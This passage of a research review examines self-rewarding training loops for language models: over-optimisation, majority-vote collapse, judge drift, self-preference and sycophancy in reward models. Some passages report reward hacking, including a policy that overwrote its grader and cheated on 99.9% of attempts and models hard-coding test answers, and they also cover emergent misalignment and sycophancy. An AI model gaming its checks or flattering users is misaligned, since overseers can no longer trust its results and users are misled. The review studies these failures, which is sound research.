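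| Choice | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data for the new proxy | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything so far | Everything so far |
| Reward for the policy | Latest proxy, the average or minimum of all proxies' scores, or one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies |
| Where the policy restarts | Its last version, a blend of its last starting point and last version, or the original fine-tuned model | The original fine-tuned model |

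Over-optimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and ended below zero. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that divergence with every way of choosing the preference data, provided the policy restarted from the original model. Improvements became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

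The distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again as the policy went further from its starting point, even when their averages were close. This matters because the policy learns to produce the highest-scoring answers, which have little effect on an average.

Pooling the data gave the best results, but it also gave the fourth proxy four times as many comparisons as the first, so some of its advantage may come from having more labels, whichever policy wrote the answers. A run that collected all 4,000 comparisons at the start would show how much. The version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more labels than the first round and still did much better, so training the proxy on answers from an optimised policy helps by itself. The first round may have been unusually easy to beat, though, since Gao's proxies needed more than 1,000 comparisons to begin learning much.

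The policy's starting point in each round strongly affected the results. When the policy continued from its last version, it over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, so the new reward model had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending in the earlier starting point led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most still could not recover.

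This is a concern for self-rewarding loops, in which each round normally continues from the last policy. Gao's prediction is based on the same arrangement. The results from Wolf and colleagues do not refute it, because they ran each round well past the peak in true reward, while the formula is most favourable when the policy moves only a short distance per round. Their results suggest that developers who continue from the last policy need to stop each round before the true reward falls. In practice, they would need an outside measure to know when to stop.

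Larger proxies changed some of these comparisons. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or the minimum of all the proxies' scores worked nearly as well as pooling the data, and blended restarts also improved. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of the options may not hold for large ones. Keeping old data also helped in Gauthier and colleagues' toy problem, even without foresighted policy optimisation.

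### When good answers carry a bias

Retraining works less well when the preference labels don't distinguish a fault in the answers from a strength. In most pipelines, the policy writes both answers in each pair, and the label records which is better but not why. If the policy's better answers also tend to promote a particular brand, annotators will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to favour the brand as well, even if the annotators are unbiased.

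In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a policy to link quality with a bias. Preference training then amplified the bias, and this happened with several kinds of bias. When they removed the link with quality, the amplification disappeared. GPT-4.1 provided the labels and judged the results, so this experiment has no known true reward, although people who labelled a sample of the pairs showed a similar pattern.

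They then tried five rounds of retraining on pooled data, restarting from the initial policy each time. The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. The fifth round largely suppressed it, but answer quality also improved more slowly in that round. By then nearly all the new answers were biased, and a pair in which both answers have the same bias contains no information about it. Adding such pairs diluted the earlier ones that had favoured the bias, which weakened it even though no label had marked it as a fault.

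Hahm and colleagues leave open whether this kind of link arises in ordinary training. If it does, replacing the annotators with the policy's own judgement would not remove it, because a judge that correctly preferred the better answers would still reinforce whatever is linked to them.

### A loop without outside labels

In all the retraining experiments above, something other than the policy labelled the new answers. This is the main obstacle to applying their findings to self-rewarding models, whose own labels may have the same faults that retraining is meant to correct.

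The blog post *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a policy writes sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight. A formula sets the true quality of each of the 4,096 possible outputs, so Sarr could calculate the policy's average quality without sampling. The judge initially encodes the formula only partially and then updates on the policy's outputs.

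True quality rose in the first round and then levelled off, while the judge's average score for the policy kept rising. The policy soon produced almost the same output every time. The judge's ranking of all 4,096 outputs also became less like the true ranking.

Freezing the judge kept its ranking accurate but barely changed the final quality, which was 1.61 compared with 1.59 when the judge updated continually. Updating the judge once for every ten policy updates gave 1.91, and adding occasional corrections from a small set of true labels gave 1.98. Sarr concludes that a judge should change more slowly than the policy it grades. The toy experiment used two very small networks and no language, so its results suggest this idea but can't establish it for language models. A more direct test would run a self-rewarding language model for several rounds and score every checkpoint with a gold reward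 model that labels none of the training data.

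## Long training runs on problems with checkable answers

Researchers can use mathematics problems to test a self-scoring loop without building a gold reward model. They train the policy on its own votes or confidence, and use the correct answers only to measure how often that signal is right.

### An early match, then a decline

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. One run rewarded answers that matched the majority of eight samples, and another rewarded answers that matched the answer key. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

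At first, the voting run matched or beat the answer-key run on all three sets. Later, its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising, which is over-optimisation. *Reward accuracy*, the share of sampled answers that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the answer key, also fell. Gupta and Joshi report that it fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in one run within roughly 260 steps, or about one pass through the problems.

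To see whether poor settings were to blame, He and colleagues varied four of them:

- **Samples per vote:** With 32 samples the run collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer it lasted the whole pass. A larger vote identifies the model's favourite answer more reliably, but it also pulls the model towards that answer faster.
- **Updates per batch:** One update per batch of 64 problems was the most stable. Splitting the batch into 64 small updates made the run collapse within 20 steps, probably because the rewards were out of date by the later updates.
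- **KL penalty:** A penalty with a beta of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.
- **Sampling temperature:** This controls how random the samples are. Low temperatures made the votes unstable, and high ones reduced the best accuracy the run reached.

Even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes. When He and colleagues collected votes once on 1,024 problems and reused them for 1,024 updates, the voting reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero on all three test sets. That run used small updates, which were also the least stable with fresh votes, so it isn't a fair test of reusing votes in general.

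He and colleagues conclude that the choice of method and settings affects when a model collapses but does not prevent collapse. Their evidence is strongest for one small model. In shorter runs on the same problems, reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 0.8 throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on long worked solutions. Larger models did not last longer, and Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B.

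These differences may help in choosing a model. He and colleagues counted the steps until reward accuracy fell below 1% for seven models, using settings that speed up collapse. The counts ranged from 14 to 195, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven on correct answers. Calculating reward accuracy requires correct answers, although He and colleagues describe the test as needing none.

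### How different rewards fail

He and colleagues compared five rewards on the same model and problems, tuning the settings for each. They failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline:** Majority voting and self-certainty lost accuracy slowly and did not collapse within one pass.
- **Very short answers:** This happened when the reward was the probability of the whole answer, which falls with every extra token.
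- **Repetition:** This happened with two rewards that average over tokens, one using the log-probability of each token and the other the entropy of each prediction. Repeated text is easy to predict, so adding more of it raises the average.

A gradual decline under voting can still end with the model being rewarded for wrong answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a run in which Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions. One question asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration. At step 846, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. All the sampled answers were 0, so they matched the majority and earned full reward.

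A model in this state is unlikely to recover through voting, because GRPO provides no training signal on a question when every answer earns the same reward.

In the same study, voting improved only models with extra mathematical training. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse with every model and subject, whereas He and colleagues found it to be one of the two most stable rewards. The two teams used different models and problems, and it's unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

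Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained by voting on the test problems themselves. Together, they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve another 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. The convergence theorem for majority votes predicts such losses on problems that a model only occasionally gets right.

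### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues examined this sharpening more closely by training on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time. The reward was the average log-probability per token. In each of 100 rounds, the model sampled eight answers to the problem. The researchers tracked the answer it gave when it always chose the most likely next token.

In 22 cases, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct, which reflects the model before training more than the method.

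Training on one problem also affected others. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. However, these two had also become right when the model trained on them directly, so the model already tended to be more confident in their correct answers. The experiment shows that such transfer can happen, but not how common it is.

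### Small training sets

When a model trains on its own votes, the number of training problems strongly affects whether training stays stable. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each. The runs on 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while every run on 512 or more over-optimised. When they repeated the experiment with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

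They suggest that a model trained on a few problems memorises answers to those problems and otherwise changes little. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. GRPO itself may also stop these runs, because with only 32 problems the samples soon agree on an answer to each one and the updates shrink to nothing. With a larger set, the samples still disagree on some problems, so the policy keeps changing.

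This makes voting safer for adapting a model to a small test set than for training it on a large collection. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, voting raised accuracy without causing collapse during the run. Accuracy also rose on AIME 2024, which was not used in training.

He and colleagues then tried 32 problems for which the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of 64 samples. No vote matched the answer key during the 100 training steps, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. The model may have learned something general about solving problems. It may also have learned to finish its solutions in the required format, which wrong votes reward just as well as correct ones. Training with random rewards on the same 32 problems would help separate these explanations.

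### Why wrong votes can push the right way

Part of the explanation is that a wrong label does not make every reward wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one of Zuo and colleagues' voting runs, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

Suppose a model samples 64 answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong, and the most common one appears five times. The vote wrongly rewards those five and correctly gives nothing to the other 59, so 92% of the rewards are right. If the model later gives that wrong answer all 64 times, none of the rewards are right. Reward accuracy can therefore start high and fall to zero without the label changing.

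The 92% figure also overstates how well the vote works. After GRPO standardises the rewards, each of the five rewarded answers gets +3.4 and each of the others gets −0.29, so the five wrong rewards have as much total weight as the 59 correct ones.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the effect of a label depends on the rest of the batch. A training step adds the updates from many problems and applies the total to one set of parameters. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the damage depends on whether the updates from many wrong labels point in the same direction.

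Imagine a batch of 100 problems, with 70 correct labels and 30 wrong ones. Each correct label pushes the model one unit in a useful direction, and each wrong label pushes it one unit sideways:

| Sideways pushes | 100 problems | 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| In unrelated directions | About 5.5 units, against 70 useful ones (8%) | About 17 units, against 700 useful ones (2.5%) |
| All in the same direction | 30 units, against 70 useful ones (43%) | 300 units, against 700 useful ones (43%) |

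Unrelated updates in a batch mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number, but updates that share a direction add up, however large the batch.

Wilson and colleagues tested which case applies to majority votes. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the updates from correct labels on different problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.022, where 0 means unrelated directions. For the errors that voting introduced, the average was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards.

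They also compared whole updates. Even two updates based on correct answers differ if they come from different problems, so the researchers split the problems into halves, A and B, and corrected for this:

```
corrected similarity  =  cos( vote on A, key on B )
                         / √[ cos( key on A, key on B ) × cos( vote on A, vote on B ) ]
```

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the three cosines were 0.399, 0.438 and 0.362, which give a result of about 1. The other four models' results were also close to 1, so on average the votes and the answer key pushed the model in the same direction. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the voting update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them.

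Further tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base support the distinction between scattered and shared errors. Flipping 30% of the correct rewards at random shrank the expected update to 40% of its size but left its direction unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short incorrect ones eliminated the update's agreement with the answer key. Rewards for confidence and scores from a learned reward model also agreed less well with the answer key than the model's own votes did. A fixed reward model that makes the same kind of mistake on every problem can therefore do worse than those votes.

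### Where the favourable account stops

The argument by Wilson and colleagues is compatible with the single-problem experiments, because a batch of one has no other problems to outweigh a wrong label. It also explains how training can do better than the starting model's own majority vote. On MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues' training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 answers from 66.4% to 85.2%. If each problem had only reinforced its own majority answer, the vote's accuracy could not have changed. The benchmark's problems may have been in this model's earlier training data, which could have made the gain easier.

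The gradient comparison leaves out some of the hardest problems. On 92 of the 256 problems in the main batch, every sample got the same reward under the answer key, so there was no answer-key update to compare with the update from voting. On some of these problems, every sample was wrong. If two or more of the wrong answers agreed, voting could still train the model towards a mistake.

The agreement in direction is also only local. Training on correct answers still produced higher majority-vote accuracy on new problems, while training on votes mainly made single answers more consistent. Wilson and colleagues found scattered errors at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, but the collapses in other studies came much later, at several hundred steps. A policy that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, so a larger batch can't cancel it. Wilson and colleagues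 expect voting to fail when a model has widely shared misconceptions or returns to the same problems until its errors accumulate.

The number of errors in a signal does not alone determine whether a run collapses, because the policy may be unable to exploit them. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer and kept the replacements fixed. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept improving with up to 70% of labels replaced. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse with 50% replaced. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which similar labels lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

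Voting lets the policy change the label to match whatever answer is easiest to repeat, whereas a fixed wrong label can teach a mistake but stays the same. This would explain why Qwen models tolerated many wrong labels on science but Qwen2.5-3B collapsed under voting, although the two experiments used different numbers of problems.

Gupta and Joshi review two studies of programming tasks that show the same contrast. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), fixed tests accepted some incorrect programs. This inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other tasks almost unchanged, and the problem did not grow over 800 steps. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the policy could overwrite the program that graded it, and Phi-4-mini ended up cheating on 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of the tasks.

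### Delaying collapse or correcting the vote

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, an ICML 2026 paper, attributes the failure of self-rewarded training to three problems with the reward: it is noisy, it depends too closely on the model's own predictions, and its errors are unbalanced between rewarding wrong answers too much and rewarding correct ones too little.

Suppose the correct answer is 12 and a model answers 15 five times and 12 three times. Voting over-rewards five answers and under-rewards three. If training then makes the model answer 15 every time, voting over-rewards all eight and under-rewards none. The change in the model's answers has made the reward less accurate and its errors more one-sided.

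The paper's remedy, RLER, estimates rewards with several models, adjusts the balance between all-or-nothing and graded rewards, and selects training examples by how much the models disagree. The paper reports more stable training and better reasoning. The other models can offset one model's mistake, but if they all make the same mistake, measuring disagreement won't reveal it.

Rahman and colleagues instead kept the voting rule the same and improved the model before voting began. They trained a base Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 43,500 mathematics problems with checked, step-by-step reasoning. The model then improved under majority voting, whereas training on only the final solutions to the same problems did not help much. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before this stage made the gains larger.

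Three studies in Gupta and Joshi's review add outside checks during training:

- *JURY-RL* (2026) tests the majority answer with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.
- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to give some votes more weight.
- *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) buys correct labels for 20% of the problems.

| Remedy | Outside information | Reported result | Can it correct a wrong majority? |
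|---|---|---|---|
| Stable settings (He and colleagues) | None | Collapse at about 1,000 steps | No |
| RLER | None beyond the group of models | More stable training | Only if other models disagree |
| Reasoning examples before voting (Rahman and colleagues) | Checked solutions | Llama improves under voting | Only by improving the votes beforehand |
| *JURY-RL* | Proof checker | Average score of 35.40 for one model, against 35.56 with correct answers | It can reject one |
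| Weighted votes | External tool | Better than plain voting in all 15 comparisons | Yes, if the extra weight is large enough |
| Labels for 20% of problems | Correct answers | No collapse with targeted labels, but collapse with random ones | Yes, on the labelled problems |

The choice of problems to label matters because many labels would otherwise only confirm votes that are already correct. Suppose 300 of 1,000 votes are wrong and a developer can label 200 of the problems. Random labelling would correct about 60 of the wrong votes and leave 240. Perfect targeting would correct 200 and leave 100. Real targeting will be less accurate, but it can still correct many more wrong votes per label than random labelling.

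An outside check can help without being very accurate, if it is used cautiously. Of the answers the tool approved, 25% to 39% were correct. Giving those answers extra weight still improved results, but discarding everything the tool rejected made them worse. The proof checker can also mislead, because software must first translate the problem and answer into formal language. If the translation is wrong, a correct proof doesn't show that the original answer is right. About 84.5% of the answers the pipeline accepted were correct.

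A fifth of the labels will not always be enough. In another study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, the policy could learn to trick a faulty checker. Using a perfect checker instead on every tenth step let the policy recover from stalled learning, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

He et al. leave general self-rewarding methods out of their analysis, so their closest evidence on these methods comes from the Countdown runs in which the model checked its own solutions. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the checker, then recovered and stayed above 0.5. The true success rate kept rising, from just over 60% to more than 80% for an instruction-trained Qwen3-1.7B. Open-ended answers are harder to check, so a judge's accuracy on them may not recover in the same way.

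## Tests of the model as judge on open-ended tasks

On mathematics problems, researchers can detect when a self-scoring loop goes wrong by comparing its votes with the answer key. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a condolence letter or summarizing a contract, have no answer key, so developers have to look for drift in the judge's verdicts.

### What developers can measure

Developers can measure how often the judge agrees with people and with the previous round's verdicts, whether it favours its own text, and how widely its scores vary.

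A judge can drift even if its rate of agreement with people stays the same. Suppose people have labelled 100 old pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 75 pairs in both the first and the second round. Between rounds, it may have corrected 10 errors and made 10 new ones that all favour the more confident answer.

High consistency between rounds can also be misleading. Two judges can each be right on 80% of pairs but differ in consistency. If one makes new random errors each round, its verdicts match across rounds on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the other gets the same 20% wrong every time, its verdicts always match, but it is riskier to train on because repeated errors can add up, while random ones tend to cancel.

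### Grades that don't separate answers

A judge's grades can hide preferences that the model does have. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, tested two ways of getting a preference from the same model. (The name stands for Implicit Preference Optimization, which is unrelated to the IPO loss.) One was the five-point grading prompt from Self-Rewarding. The other asked whether an answer was good and used the probability of "Yes", relative to "No", as the score. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench, a set of labelled answer pairs:

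| Model | Five-point grade | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.4% | 82.6% |

The lowest figures are far below chance, probably because the model often gave both answers the same grade and a tie counted as a failure.

General models and models specialised for code did well with the yes-or-no method, and Qwen's code models matched a trained reward model. All four mathematics models did worse than that reward model and a general instruction-trained model. Garg and colleagues suspect the format caused this, because mathematics models learn to write out their reasoning and this method takes the verdict from the first word. If so, the low scores reflect the prompt more than the models' ability to judge.

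The good results may also depend on the benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct chose correctly on 98.2% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, but on only 48.5% of those in RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and style. A model that could check the solutions should have done better than chance on both, so it may have relied on some other difference between the answers in RewardBench.

Garg and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on its own preferences for 4,000 prompts. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 53.5 to 54.4 when the preferences came from the "Yes" probability and fell to 48.0 when they came from the five-point grades. Training on the reward model's labels gave 53.1. These are single runs with a frozen judge, but whether self-judging helped seems to have depended on how the model was asked for a score.

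### Answers that become too similar

A finer scale is less useful if the answers become alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* followed Llama-3.1-8B through four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding and had GPT-4o-mini regrade the preferred and rejected answers. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold. The gap could also have shrunk because the model became worse at choosing between its answers, but its internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

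The paper argues that this similarity weakens training. With m for the margin in implicit reward, the gradient of the DPO loss is:

```
gradient  =  −beta × ( 1 − σ(m) ) × [ ∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l) ]
```

The expression in square brackets sets the direction of the update. If h_w and h_l are the vectors that represent the two answers inside the model, the paper's theorem bounds its size:

```
‖ ∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l) ‖  ≤  C × ‖ h_w − h_l ‖
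```

As the vectors approach each other, the gradient shrinks towards zero. When training raises the probability of one paraphrase and lowers that of another, the two updates nearly cancel.

The theorem treats answers as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete. Two answers that differ only in a final number could have similar vectors and still be useful for training. A vanishing gradient would stop training rather than damage the model. The paper calls the outcome a collapse, but its self-rewarding baseline kept improving on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates of 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the four rounds.

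A smaller gap also makes the labels less reliable. Suppose the judge's grade for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true gap is 0.9, the judge orders the pair correctly about 90% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, this falls to 56%.

The proposed remedy takes rejected answers from the past and preferred answers from a "future" model:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all 14.
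2. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-graded of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary future model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the current model grades one of these above its own best answer, the new answer replaces it as the preferred one.
5. DPO trains the current model on the revised pairs.

Each round includes two DPO runs, so the paper compares two rounds of this method with four rounds of self-rewarding. GPT-4o graded the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

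| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Self-Rewarding, four rounds | 19.7% | 19.9% | 8.8% |
| Past model only, four rounds | 29.1% | 25.7% | 13.4% |
| Past and future models, two rounds | 29.4% | 27.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the old rejected answers. The advantage over self-rewarding on length-controlled AlpacaEval was 12.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B, and almost nothing for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The 8-billion-parameter model gained less on tests with answer keys, scoring 56.3% against 55.0% on GSM8K and 26.2% against 23.8% on the programming test HumanEval.

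Using old answers as the rejected ones carries the same risk as EvoLM's temporal contrast. If training has mainly strengthened a habit that the judge favours, the gradient stays large while the policy drifts.

### Trusting labels less when rounds disagree

*CREAM* (2024) treats disagreement between successive rounds as a sign that the labels are unreliable. The current and previous models each rank the same answers by implicit reward. The method compares the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of answer pairs they order the same way minus the share they order differently.

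Five answers form ten pairs. If the rankings agree on eight of them, tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Rescaling tau to run from 0 to 1 and averaging it over the prompts gives a consistency rate c, which would be 0.8 if every prompt had this result. CREAM uses c to soften the labels:

```
loss  =  c × (DPO loss with the original label)
         +  (1 − c) × (DPO loss with the label reversed)
```

When c is 1, this is ordinary DPO, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. When c is 0.8, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where σ(m) = 0.8, so training stops widening the margin there. When c is 0.5, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero, so the model learns no preference from the labels.

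The paper tested Llama-3 on five benchmarks with answer keys, covering science, everyday knowledge, social reasoning and mathematics. The averages over the five are:

| Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with a grading prompt | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Self-rewarding with the implicit reward | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% |

The model averaged 80.2% before self-rewarding. In the second round, accuracy with the plain implicit reward fell on four of the five benchmarks, while accuracy with CREAM rose on all five. The benchmarks have fixed answers, so a grader that shares the judge's preferences can't explain this result. But fixed-answer tests also provide little evidence about open-ended writing.

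CREAM can detect only errors that vary between rounds. Of the two judges that are each right 80% of the time, the one with random errors would have a c of 0.68, and the one that repeats its errors would have a c of 1. The method would therefore soften the first judge's labels and leave the second judge's labels unchanged.

### When consistency strengthens a fault

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether making a model agree with itself reduces faults or reinforces them. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to each have a particular fault, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One kind used the most probable of three answers as a training example, and another had the model revise its own draft.

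Revising drafts reduced reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to software tests, in 80% of runs. It also reduced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on something like risky financial advice leads to broader harmful behaviour, in about three-quarters of runs. But sycophancy usually got worse, with training reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These figures are shares of runs and don't measure how large the changes were.

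Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training removes behaviour that varies between samples or prompts and preserves behaviour that is stable. They also prove that, for methods that choose the highest-scoring answer, selection makes a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher and rarer if they tend to score lower. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern with best-of-n sampling.

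Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake. The highest-scoring of three answers will agree with the mistake 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) if such answers always score highest, and 3% of the time (0.3³) if they always score lowest. Before training, developers can score a sample of answers and count how often the high-scoring ones agree with the mistake.

In the experiments, though, selection was often not the main cause. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers without any selection explained much of the drop in the less stable faults. Selection and revision contributed more to the rise in sycophancy.

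One of the seven methods is called Self-Rewarding, but unlike Yuan and colleagues' loop, it doesn't use preference pairs or DPO. The model writes one answer, grades it, and then trains on the answer with the grade placed in front. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about their loop.

### Preference for a model's own text

A judge may favour answers it wrote. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop, the policy writes both answers in each pair, so an equal bonus for both would cancel out. The bias matters if the answers come from different models, or if the judge favours whichever of its own answers is more typical of its style. In the second case, training would make that style more pronounced.

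This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve higher scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgement of the same answer. If the judge gives its own answers 8 and other models' answers 6, the raw gap is 2, but if the gold score for its own answers is 7.5, the measured bias is only 0.5.

A judge that can't solve a difficult question may also choose a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses such mistakes as a baseline for measuring self-preference. For example, if a judge prefers its own inferior answer in 40% of comparisons and a similarly inferior answer from another model in 35%, only the extra 5 percentage points count as self-preference.

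*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten judges' scores for their own and other models' answers. The raw difference ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Three judges scored their own answers significantly higher, and two scored them significantly lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for other differences.

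*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in all the judges it tested on medical questions. It compared how different judges ranked the same answer, and the estimated bias towards a judge's own answers ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places. The size of the bias did not follow the quality of the answers.

This result also depended on the measure used. A GPT judge called Terra had the most negative bias in points, at −0.75 on a five-point scale, yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competing ones. A strict judge can give its own answer a low score and still rank it above the others. Because DPO uses only the order of two answers, a bias in ranking matters more for preference training than a bias in points.

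### Style in frozen reward models

Using a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem of style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models favoured the writing styles of particular language models. They calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, then correlated this relative probability with the reward. A positive correlation means answers closer to that model's style tended to score higher.

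| Reward model | Correlation with its base model's style | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |

Any preference for the base model's style was therefore weak and inconsistent. All five reward models, including an older one, had their strongest positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The analysis doesn't separate style from quality, so answers in that model's style may also have been better. However, Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

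The same reward models were sycophantic. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model preferred the correct answer, then added a user's incorrect suggestion to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the reward models preferred the incorrect answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction from a reward model's activations reduced its biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty, but did not reliably fix sycophancy or sensitivity to style.

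### Whether written criteria help

Developers might give the judge written principles to avoid such biases. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Constitutions to Control*, using Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public description of how its models should behave. They turned it into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in the experiments. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each ranked answers guided by the constitution and scored every answer on each criterion. The researchers then used a linear model to estimate how much weight each criterion had in the rankings.

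The constitution discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma's rankings. Its weight was near zero in Qwen's rankings and negative in GPT-OSS's. A developer who saw only the constitution and Gemma's overall rankings could easily have missed this mismatch.

Separate weights also make it possible to correct a reward that favors flattery. Suppose the reward is the accuracy score plus 0.3 times the sycophancy score. An honest answer with an accuracy score of 4 and a sycophancy score of 0 gets a reward of 4.0, while a flattering answer with scores of 3.8 and 2 gets 4.4. Changing the sycophancy weight to −0.3 lowers the flattering answer's reward to 3.2, below the honest answer's 4.0.

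Gaebler and colleagues used corrected rewards of this kind to choose training examples. They then asked the trained models to rate the same text after a user said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings for all three models. The penalty also worked on arguments, although the training examples included only poems and mathematical solutions.

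Written criteria can also prevent a reward model from learning some biases. When Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations, policies trained with ordinary reward models became more stereotyped, while those trained with the criteria changed little. The criteria could record that an answer treated men and women differently, but not which group benefited, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype.

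These results support scoring criteria separately more than they support giving a judge a list of principles. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family even when they use rubrics, so the scoring can still be biased. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiments, the model being trained also scored the criteria, so it could have missed some of its own sycophancy. The researchers selected answers from fixed pools and did not test whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning would learn to exploit the scores.

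The developer also cannot directly control a behaviour that the criteria omit. This is a particular risk when the policy writes its own rubric, because it may leave out the behaviour it is drifting towards.

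## Use in the training of large released models

Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have let large models judge some of their own answers during training. Their publications describe the external signals used to ground these judgements, but rarely include tests of how much self-judging improves the models.

### Written principles and a model's own votes

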